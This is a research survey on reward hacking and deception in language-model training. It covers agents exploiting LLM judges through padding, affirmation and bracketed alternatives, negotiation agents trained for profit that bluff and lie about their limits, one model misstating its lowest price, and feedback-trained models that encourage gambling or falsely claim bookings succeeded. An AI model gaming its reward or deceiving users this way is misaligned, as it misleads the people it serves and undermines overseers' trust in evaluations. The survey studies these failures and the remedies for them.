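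Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the gap for an output y to a prompt x as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

where r* is what the developers want and r̃ is the reward they can measure. A judge has to compress honesty, tact and success into one number, so very different conversations can get the same score, and training drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce. Training also leads the agent to write kinds of text on which nobody has compared the judge with people.

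The telling sign of reward hacking is a gap that grows during training. A gap alone doesn't prove it because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a judge might always score one point too high.

### Sotopia-π: imitation, then self-training

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. GPT-4 wrote 100 new scenarios for each stage, and ten pairs of characters played each one. In the first stage, GPT-4 played both characters and rated how far each had reached its goal, and the researchers trained Mistral to reproduce the better conversations. In the second stage, the trained agent talked to a copy of itself, GPT-4 rated the conversations, and the agent trained on the best fifth of its own conversations in each scenario. This method is simpler than GRPO because it never makes bad conversations less likely, but what the agent learns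 still depends on GPT-4's scores.

People then rated 28 conversations per agent, drawn from Sotopia's 14 hard scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the partner. The raters didn't know which model played which character. The table shows the average goal scores.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-training only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
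| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Imitation, then self-training | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the best trained agent almost as highly as itself, but people rated the agent about a point lower than GPT-4. The researchers concluded that language model judges overestimate agents trained specifically for social interaction.

Most of the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's appeared during imitation, which raised GPT-4's ratings by 1.57 points and people's by 0.66. Later self-training added 0.89 and 0.74, so people confirmed most of its benefit. A small model may learn GPT-4's manner of speaking faster than its skill at getting results, and the judge may reward that manner. But the conversations for imitation were also chosen using GPT-4's ratings, so the experiment can't separate the effects of copying and selection.

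The gap in the overall score was almost the same for the untrained agent (0.84) and the best trained agent (0.85). The gap grew most on the goal score, which was used to select the training data. We would expect this if training had exploited the judge's errors, but the gap also grew for knowledge and material benefits.

The partner's scores suggest that the trained agent may have learned to reach friendly agreements on the other side's terms, which GPT-4, as the judge, then overrated as successes. When GPT-4 was the agent, people gave it 5.25 for reaching its goal and gave its partner 3.64. They gave the best trained agent 4.29 and its partner 5.55. The researchers interpret the partner's higher scores as a sign that both sides more often got what they wanted.

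These results are uncertain because each agent had only 28 conversations. The difference between 4.29 and 5.25 is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and neither is the best agent's improvement over the untrained model, though it comes close (p = 0.06). The correlation between GPT-4's and people's goal scores was 0.86 for the GPT-4 agent and 0.58 for the best trained agent, but with so small a sample, the true value for the trained agent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.78. The main evidence is that the gap between GPT-4's and people's scores was larger for every trained agent than for the model it started from.

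### Does Sotopia-RL escape the problem?

Yu and colleagues trained Sotopia-RL on GPT-4o's ratings of single remarks, and they flatly deny that its improvement is reward hacking. They count an improvement as reward hacking if it depends on one partner or one judge, or if people don't see it. The table shows Sotopia-RL's gain in goal score over the imitation-trained model it started from, with different models as judge or partner.

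| Model | Gain with this judge | Gain with this partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Imitation-trained model | – | 0.99 |

The results with different judges support Yu and colleagues. If the agent had learned quirks peculiar to GPT-4o, its gain should be largest with GPT-4o as judge, but the gains are larger with GPT-4 and Claude. The results with different partners give less support. All five gains are positive, but the agent improved by only 0.17 points with Claude as partner, so much of its advantage depends on its partner.

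People's ratings are the most important test.

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | People's score | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

Agents trained with the full Sotopia-RL scored 0.97 higher than those trained with Sotopia-π's method when the language model judge rated them, and 0.48 higher when people did. The switch from Sotopia-π's method to the goal reward raised both scores by similar amounts, 0.37 for the judge and 0.39 for people. Adding rewards for relationship and knowledge then raised the judge's score by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues had proposed these extra rewards partly to protect against reward hacking.

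The rising correlation supports the paper's position, because it means that GPT-4o's ranking of the agent's conversations came closer to people's. In Sotopia-π, by contrast, the correlation was lowest for the best agent. GRPO depends only on differences within a group, so a judge that ranks well can be useful for training even if all its scores are too high. However, a correlation can't detect a habit that raises every score equally. If the agent pads its remarks in every conversation and the judge adds two points each time, the ranking doesn't change.

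Sotopia-RL did acquire a habit of this kind. Its remarks averaged 77 words, compared with 37 for the imitation-trained model, and its conversations averaged 19.6 turns out of a possible 20, up from 14.4. Yu and colleagues interpret this as richer participation, which may be partly right. They could test this by shortening the remarks without changing their substance and having GPT-4o score the conversations again.

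The agent also became worse at keeping secrets, which its reward didn't cover. Across all 90 scenarios, its score for secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61, and to −1.31 when the goal counted double.

The human study has the same weakness as Sotopia-π's, with 28 conversations per agent. GPT-4o's figures match its averages over the full set of 140 conversations, so the judge and the people probably didn't rate the same sample. Four internal raters scored the conversations without knowing which method they were rating. According to the appendix, they also rated the imitation-trained model, but the paper doesn't give that score, so the published human ratings don't show how much reinforcement learning itself helped. No one talked to the agent. The ratings suggest that Sotopia-RL improved by perhaps half as much as the judge reported, and the increase in the gap from 1.41 to 1.92 is some evidence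 of reward hacking.

### What agreement between judges proves

Five judges that agree are worth less than they seem if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 labelling questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth is

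$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51, and that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. If the errors of Sotopia-RL's five judges correlate about as strongly as in these two panels, they are worth between 2 and 3 independent ones.

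Neither panel rated conversations, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They also describe judges reading ordinary text, and training could make the problem worse, because an agent that learns to exploit one judge will often exploit weaknesses that judge shares with the others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable reward checks, describes policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. Their outputs also deceived the stronger judge meant to catch such cheating, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing test.

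Comparing a judge with a checkable result avoids the problem of shared errors. *SocialGym* (2026) had a model score 4,588 game episodes on Sotopia's seven dimensions. When two players in the same competitive game earned different rewards, the judge gave the higher score to the one with the higher reward 92.5% of the time. However, the judge could see from the transcript who had won, which makes this agreement less reassuring. The judge also gave nearly everyone a perfect score for social rules, because deception within a game did not count as a violation.

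### Padding, affirmation and hedging

The clearest examples of exploited judges in dialogue come from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict the next line in everyday conversations written by people. A second copy of the same model compared each prediction with the real line and gave up to 1 point each for similar meaning and for including all the information.

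During training with the judge, the reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2 for the version with a reasoning trace and about 1.4 for the version without one. Two people then chose blind between the model's lines and the real ones. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons, but neither trained version won any.

The models had learned to write very long replies, repeatedly affirm what the other person had said, and ask needless questions. They also repeated recent lines word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets. Listing alternatives can increase the reward. Suppose someone says that their train leaves at six, and the real reply is "I'll drive you to the station." A reply that offers to drive them, call a taxi, or walk with them is more likely to contain the right offer, and the judge's criteria don't penalize the other two.

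The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other exploits replaced them. All of the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't show that Claude would have been a safe judge, because the trained model had not trained against it and so had no chance to learn to exploit its weaknesses.

Gandhi and colleagues also considered rewards for style and intention, which might have counted against such unnatural replies. They dropped both because even Claude's scores correlated only weakly with human scores (0.35 for style and 0.34 for intention). The reward was therefore limited to qualities a judge could rate tolerably well, which excluded much of what makes a reply sound human.

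### Predicting which weakness training will find

A judge may have dozens of flaws, but training usually exploits only a few. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) showed that researchers can predict which flaw training will exploit first. The study used mathematics problems and judges that compare an answer with the solution. Some of these judges accept a lone bracket, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer.

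Training can reinforce such a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here N is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), p̂ is the share of answers that use the trick before training, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If 4% of answers use a trick and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded about six times per step. If only 0.3% of answers use a trick, it is rewarded less than once per step on average, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

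Policies learned to exploit a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the trick they exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified this trick in six of those runs, and the policy's habits alone identified it in two. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

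Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick the judge accepts is often the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Blocking one trick mostly led to another. In two runs where the researchers blocked the previously dominant trick, another took over only 10 and 20 steps later. The same thing happened when Gandhi and colleagues filtered their model's replies, though the effect was less measurable.

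The experiment was limited to a single policy model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model hardly ever produced these tricks by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first trained it to use them. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once that exploit appears in most answers, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

Nobody has tested the prediction on dialogue, but the reasoning should carry over. Chatbots already pad and affirm often, so these habits could have high exposure even if the judge only slightly prefers them. Before training, a developer could count how often the agent pads its remarks and have the judge score the same remarks with and without the padding.

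### How well the remedies work

Rewarding several dimensions is supposed to make exploitation harder because an agent has to satisfy all of them. In Sotopia-RL, this raised the goal score given by human raters by only 0.09 points. The gain may have been small partly because the same model wrote all the ratings, so a long and friendly remark could raise several at once. Additional dimensions still help protect what they cover, whereas secrets leaked when the reward did not cover secrecy.

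Another remedy is to replace a general score with yes-or-no criteria. Wang and colleagues used such criteria in SocialRL and argue that they are more stable and easier to inspect than a general score. In their method, however, the judge is given the remark before it writes the criteria, so it could produce criteria that the remark already meets. SocialRL's results also come from judges, so they can't show whether this remedy works.

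Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested fixed criteria on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge but rejected by all three stronger judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a much stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

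Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied what was required, or only matched the general topic. Because of the first mistake, an agent can earn the point for a social criterion such as "acknowledges the partner's worry and proposes a solution" by expressing sympathy alone.

A stronger judge also can't correct for what the criteria leave out. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even when a stronger judge graded the training, judges shown no criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Criteria still seem worth using, because the synthesis also reports that a judge with a checklist trained better policies than specialized reward models did, even though those models scored higher on a standard accuracy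 test.

Judges from different model families can catch errors that only one family makes, and a stronger judge that takes no part in training can show when to stop. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the score on a separate health test peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, although the training reward was still rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy itself that takes less compute to check. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score.

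An auditor can also look for the exploits directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and tests whether an automated auditor can detect the resulting exploits. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments of this kind in which models learned to exploit six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditor given no information about the judge flagged all six runs.

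Human ratings remain the best check on errors that language model judges share, but the published samples are too small. If ratings vary as much as they did in *SOTOPIA-π*, a difference of 0.48 points would be statistically significant only with roughly 250 conversations per agent, nine times as many as either study used. People also have to rate the newest version of the agent, since the gap between the judges' scores and human ratings can grow during training.

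Gandhi and colleagues propose doing without a judge. Their model writes a reasoning trace z for a conversation x, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to y, the line the person really wrote. Training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(y \mid x, z)\bigr]$$

A reasoning trace gets a higher reward if it makes the real reply easier to predict. Padding does not raise the reward, because the model is not rewarded for the text it writes.

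| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning trace | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning trace | −10.2 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood reward with reasoning trace | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The log-probabilities (closer to zero is better) favour the two methods that train on them, so the win rates are the fairer comparison. The difference between those two methods is too small to mean much with 100 examples. In one example, someone hopes that their runaway cat will return. The model trained with the likelihood reward replies that it is sorry, and that it has a cat too, who is very cute. The researchers consider this reply empathetic, but it may not comfort someone whose cat is missing.

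This remedy suits a model that should talk like a person, such as a simulated partner. It is less useful for an agent with a goal, since it rewards matching a person's reply whether or not that reply worked. A model that learns to sell phones this way is not rewarded for getting a better price than the sellers in its data.

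## Bargaining agents that learn to deceive

When two agents haggle over a price, a program can calculate the reward from the price they agree on, so a judge's errors can't explain what the agents learn. The agents can still learn to exploit a weak partner or to lie.

Each side in a negotiation has a reservation price, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. If a buyer would pay up to $56 for a bottle of cologne and the seller would accept as little as $23.24, any price in between benefits both. The $32.76 between the two limits is the surplus, and they bargain over how to split it. Prices mentioned in conversation are ambiguous, since "$40" might be an offer or what a shop charges. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents make binding offers separately from their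 messages, as do the other bargaining studies described here.

### Measuring deception

Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional and whether someone can deceive by staying silent. Researchers mostly avoid these questions by measuring either whether a statement contradicts what the speaker was told or whether it moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, compared both kinds of measure. Their falsehood count is the share of a speaker's remarks that a judge with access to the facts marks as false. Their own measure, belief misalignment, is

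$$M = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i \left|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{end}}\right| - \sum_i \left|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{start}}\right|\right)$$

where φ_i is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, b_i is how likely the listener thinks it is, and n is the number of remarks the speaker made. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the dialogue. A positive result means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

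In the earlier example of the used car with a worn clutch, the seller would accept as little as $3,000. The car is worth $3,600 to the buyer as it is, and would be worth $5,000 with a sound clutch. The buyer at first thinks the clutch is equally likely to be worn or sound, so would pay up to $4,300. Suppose the price always ends up halfway between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. The buyer asks about the clutch, and the seller has three possible replies.

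| Seller's reply | Buyer's belief that the clutch is sound | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's real gain | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the wear | 0% | $3,300 | $300 | $300 | −0.5 |
| Talks about the new tyres | 50% | $3,650 | $650 | −$50 | 0 |
| Says the clutch is fine | 90% | $3,930 | $930 | −$330 | 0.4 |

If these three replies formed a GRPO group with the seller's gain as the reward, the lie would get an advantage of 1.18, the evasion 0.09 and the honest answer −1.27. Training would reinforce the lie most and the evasion slightly.

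Both measures detect the lie but miss the evasion, which also leaves the buyer with a bad deal. Belief misalignment can miss the lie too if the seller also tells the truth about the battery. If that moves the buyer's belief about the battery 40 points closer to the truth, the total is zero, although the falsehood count would still record the lie.

Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were. The ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with the falsehood count, so they seem to depend more on how far a speaker misled the listener than on how many false statements the speaker made.

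### A buyer trained on prices alone

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer, with an untrained copy of the model as the seller. They used 802 products from Amazon listings for training and 128 for testing. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds, and in each round both sides wrote a private thought, a message and a formal action such as an offer. A program prevented the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from a seller mistakenly agreeing to a loss.

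For a deal at price P, with budget B and seller's cost C, the reward is

$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

limited to between −1 and 1. Ending without a deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. In the cologne example, a price of $30 earns 0.79 and a price of $56 earns nothing. In some scenarios the budget is below the seller's cost, so every possible deal has a negative reward and the buyer should walk away.

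Liu and colleagues describe four stages over 60 training steps with GRPO. The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. In the first 12 steps, its opening offers fell steeply. By step 20 they were so low that sellers often refused, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal reached its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and that share recovered. From about step 30 it opened lower again, but around 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. The researchers attribute this last stage to persuasion, but they didn't test the buyer without its messages, so it may simply have learned when to raise its offer.

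| Buyer | Reward with Qwen3 seller | Deals | Reward with GPT-5.4 seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.32 | 91.8% | 0.12 | 92.6% |

The first comparison favours the trained buyer because it had practised against that seller. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half but was still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. Some of what the trained buyer learned about bargaining therefore also works against a stronger seller.

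Liu and colleagues didn't measure honesty, but their sample transcript suggests that the buyer may have learned to deceive. The untrained buyer offered $56 for the cologne, truthfully called this its maximum budget, and earned nothing. The trained buyer, with the same budget, opened at $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". At $30 it claimed, "I can go no higher," and the seller accepted. The opening closely resembles a sample reply in the buyer's instructions, which pleads a tight budget and offers $10 for an apple, so training may have reinforced a line the researchers supplied. One transcript also can't show how often the trained buyer makes such claims.

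Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce tougher bargainers. Bergemann and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on sample negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Training with GRPO then brought the deals back, but the models gave up some of the surplus. The researchers attribute this to their reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

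### Bargaining with and without private information

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, in *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), measured honesty before and after training. In their game, the buyer and seller each submit an offer and a message at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal is always worthwhile. Either both sides know each other's limit, only one does, or neither does. An uninformed agent knows only the range.

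GPT-5.2 was given both true limits and rated the conversations on how honest agents were about their own limit and how readily uninformed agents believed what they were told.

| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its limit | Ignores or questions everything |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages, but distrustfully |
| 2 | Keeps quiet about what would hurt it | Weighs claims critically |
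| 3 | Fairly open, but pursues its own interest | Tends to trust without pushing back |
| 4 | Helps the other side at its own expense | Trusts the other side at its own expense |

A tough bargainer who never misleads anyone scores 2 for honesty, so only scores below 2 indicate deception.

The researchers first tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without training them. When only one side knew both sides' price limits, that side's average honesty score was between 1.0 and 1.3. In another test, where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 could sell a loaf of bread for as little as $1.32, but it claimed that it couldn't go below $2.30 and sold the loaf at that price.

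On average, though, agents didn't gain by misleading the other side. The uninformed side got the larger share of the surplus with all five models, the opposite of what standard bargaining theory predicts. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's limit about two thirds of the time, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew the limits. They asked for more because they didn't know how far the other side could go, and informed agents gave in.

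### What training for profit changed

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as the buyer against an untrained seller, and separately as the seller against an untrained buyer. The trained side always knew both limits. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero without a deal. Nothing rewarded deception, and a small penalty discouraged the model from drifting from its original behaviour. They used GRPO and CISPO, a similar algorithm that limits each update less strictly. With both algorithms, they replaced the raw rewards with ranks within each group of 16 negotiations, so that one extreme result couldn't dominate.

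The table shows the changes measured in each agent's training condition. A price shift of 0.45 means 45% of the surplus moved from one party to the other.

| Trained role | Algorithm | Price shift | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 lower | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 lower | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 higher | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 higher | −0.72 |

The untrained model's honesty averaged about 2, so training moved it from keeping quiet towards misleading. The least honest version would score about 1.3, roughly the same as the larger models without this training, although the test conditions differed. The results also held for goods costing up to $10,000, which the agents had not trained on.

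GPT-5.2, the judge that measured honesty, was not used in training, but its individual scores are rough. One of the researchers rated 20 conversations, most of them chosen because judges had disagreed about them, and gave the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27% of the time. A second judge, GLM 5.2, re-rated every conversation and ranked the 16 experiments by honesty in almost the same order (correlation 0.98). The evidence that honesty declined is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it declined.

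The evidence that the deception produced the profit is weaker. The researchers ran the agents again, letting them exchange offers but not messages. When only the buyer knew both limits, the CISPO-trained buyer's prices were below an even split by 22% of the surplus with messages, but by only 1% without them. The researchers conclude that training taught the buyer to exploit the conversation. But the GRPO-trained buyer's advantage in the same condition was 15% with or without messages, even though its honesty had fallen about as much as the CISPO-trained buyer's.

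Without messages, the CISPO-trained seller still got high prices but closed only 2.5% of deals in one condition, down from 63%. Its messages apparently helped more to close deals than to raise the price.

The sellers succeeded partly because their partner was weak. With the CISPO-trained seller, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. The buyer knew its limit and must have offered more anyway, whereas a buyer that kept to its limit would have walked away. Liu and colleagues' program prevented the seller from making this kind of mistake, but nothing here prevented the buyer from making it.

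### Self-play favours the seller

The researchers also trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour even though both sides had the same tricks available. The shift was 15% to 23% of the surplus when the seller didn't know the buyer's limit. The two sides also closed fewer deals, and in one condition the share of possible gains they realized fell from 90% to 83%. The seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO when neither side knew the other's limit.

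Nothing in the reward favours an even split. In any completed deal, one side's gain is the other's loss, and only a failed deal hurts both. The seller gains by asking for more as long as the buyer gives in, and the buyer still earns more from a poor deal than from no deal. These incentives could keep a lopsided outcome stable once it appears. They don't explain why the seller came out ahead, but untrained Qwen3-8B already agreed to prices that favoured the seller, so self-play may have amplified that imbalance.

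### Deception without changing the weights

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) describes agents that turn to deception as they "evolve". After one session of five rounds, the agent reflects and rewrites its own text instructions once, but its model weights don't change. The experiment therefore shows what models do when they revise their strategy, not what they learn through reinforcement learning.

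Two agents compete for a client's contract. In one scenario, a shop owner needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o plays the client and, in a separate role, checks each bidder's claims against the facts.

After the revision, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% in the version whose instructions didn't mention deception, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Both figures also rose for the other five models. But lying was already common before the revision, when 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood. The revision made lying more frequent, so the researchers overstate the result when they claim that deception emerges spontaneously.

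The rise in win rates is also doubtful. The "before" figures are identical to those from an earlier test in which each bidder made a single proposal. In that test, the win rates of the two GPT-5 bidders added up to only 10%, although the client had to name a winner.

Ying and colleagues also conclude that honest strategies carry over less well to new scenarios, but the agents they instructed to be honest still included falsehoods in about 40% of their turns. Two of the three models told more than five falsehoods per session with these instructions and fewer than four without them. The researchers interpret the higher count as rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

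### Penalizing deception

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to train deception out of a model. In their task, a seller persuades a buyer to come and see a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on whole conversations, using belief misalignment as a penalty. They rescaled this measure to between 0 and 1, so the scores below are not percentages of lies.

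| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered data | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| REINFORCE with penalty | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO with penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline figure, a 77.6% reduction in deception, compares PPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 0.49. The reduction is 74% compared with the model that PPO started from. Asking for honesty in the prompt was much less reliable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model instructed to be truthful scored 0.75, worse than any model in the table.

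PPO achieved this, but the task reward fell by almost a quarter, although the researchers say there was no significant sacrifice in task performance. An honest seller can expect some loss, because buyers who want a quiet street won't buy once they know about the noise. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered data avoided the loss and still removed about 40% of the misalignment, which makes it an attractive first step.

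Language models estimated the buyer's beliefs for both the penalty and the final test, so some of the improvement may be reward hacking. Human ratings supported the measure before training, but the paper reports no human ratings for the trained seller.

In price bargaining, a program could often check a buyer's claims about its budget against the real figure. Liu and colleagues gave a −1 penalty for offers above the budget, which cut the share of negotiations with such offers from 10.35% to 0.10%. A similar penalty for false statements about the budget seems worth trying, although it would miss vaguer claims such as being "tight on budget".

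### Is bluffing a fault?

People who haggle expect each other to exaggerate. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to be truthful about material facts, but the settlement a client would accept doesn't ordinarily count as one. A buyer who hears "I can't go any lower" can test the claim by refusing. The buyer still knows what the goods are worth to them, so a bluff can make them lose part of the surplus, or the deal, but it shouldn't make them pay more than the goods are worth.

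A lie about the goods can do that. In the car example, the buyer loses $330 and finds out only when the clutch fails. A bidder who promises a website in 14 days but needs 21 does the same to a client who plans a launch around that promise.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues' honesty score mostly measures bluffing, because it concerns what agents claim about their own limits. Their results therefore show that training for profit increased bluffing, not that it produced fraud. The worry is that the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. An agent that learns that false statements get it a better price could lie about a car's clutch as well as its own budget, but none of these studies tested whether training on one kind of lie leads to the other.

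Bluffing is acceptable only if both sides expect it, as they do in hidden-role games, where the rules require some players to lie. But a customer who asks a shop's chatbot for its best price may take the answer literally. Models can also apply the term too broadly. In Ying and colleagues' study, the model Kimi-K2 admitted giving misleading information about its alternatives, but called this bluffing and a standard practice in competitive bargaining. Developers would do better to decide for themselves what agents may do, by allowing them to keep their limits secret but penalizing false statements about what they are selling.

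## Manipulation learned from user approval

A model rewarded for a thumbs-up from the user can earn it by giving better answers or by influencing the user to like worse ones. In a 2024 experiment, models trained on simulated user approval learned to encourage drug use and theft, but only with users who welcomed it. A few months later, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, a problem it blamed partly on training with their ratings.

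### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that existing definitions draw on four concepts. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if it appears to have reasoned or planned how the influence would serve its goal. The influence is covert to the degree that the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to change them. It is harmful if the person would have been better off without it.

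Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot whether to quit. If the chatbot openly argues for quitting, it is persuading, because its aim is clear to the smoker. If it claims that nicotine patches never work, it is deceiving. But it could also respond to the smoker's fear of falling behind at work by repeatedly mentioning how stressful the job is, until the smoker gives up on quitting and thanks it for understanding. This is manipulation even if every sentence is true, because manipulation, unlike deception, can work by exploiting a fear or a craving instead of a false belief.

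Any of the four concepts can be present without the others. A model may have an incentive that it never acts on, and covert influence isn't always clearly bad. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, mainly because people don't bother to change it. Intent is the hardest to establish, since nobody can read a language model's goals directly. Developers can change the incentive most easily, because it comes from the training they set up.

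### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models in four kinds of conversation.

| Use | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a problem such as gambling | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a flight, table or ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, put the user off or keep asking for details |
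| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. After each reply, a language model playing the user rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gave 8 a probability of 50%, 9 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 20%, the reply scored 7.7.

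Real users rarely click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the researchers counted only the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They had found that models were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally when asked directly.

The training algorithm was Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't need several replies to the same prompt, so it suits the feedback that companies get from users. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. A simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

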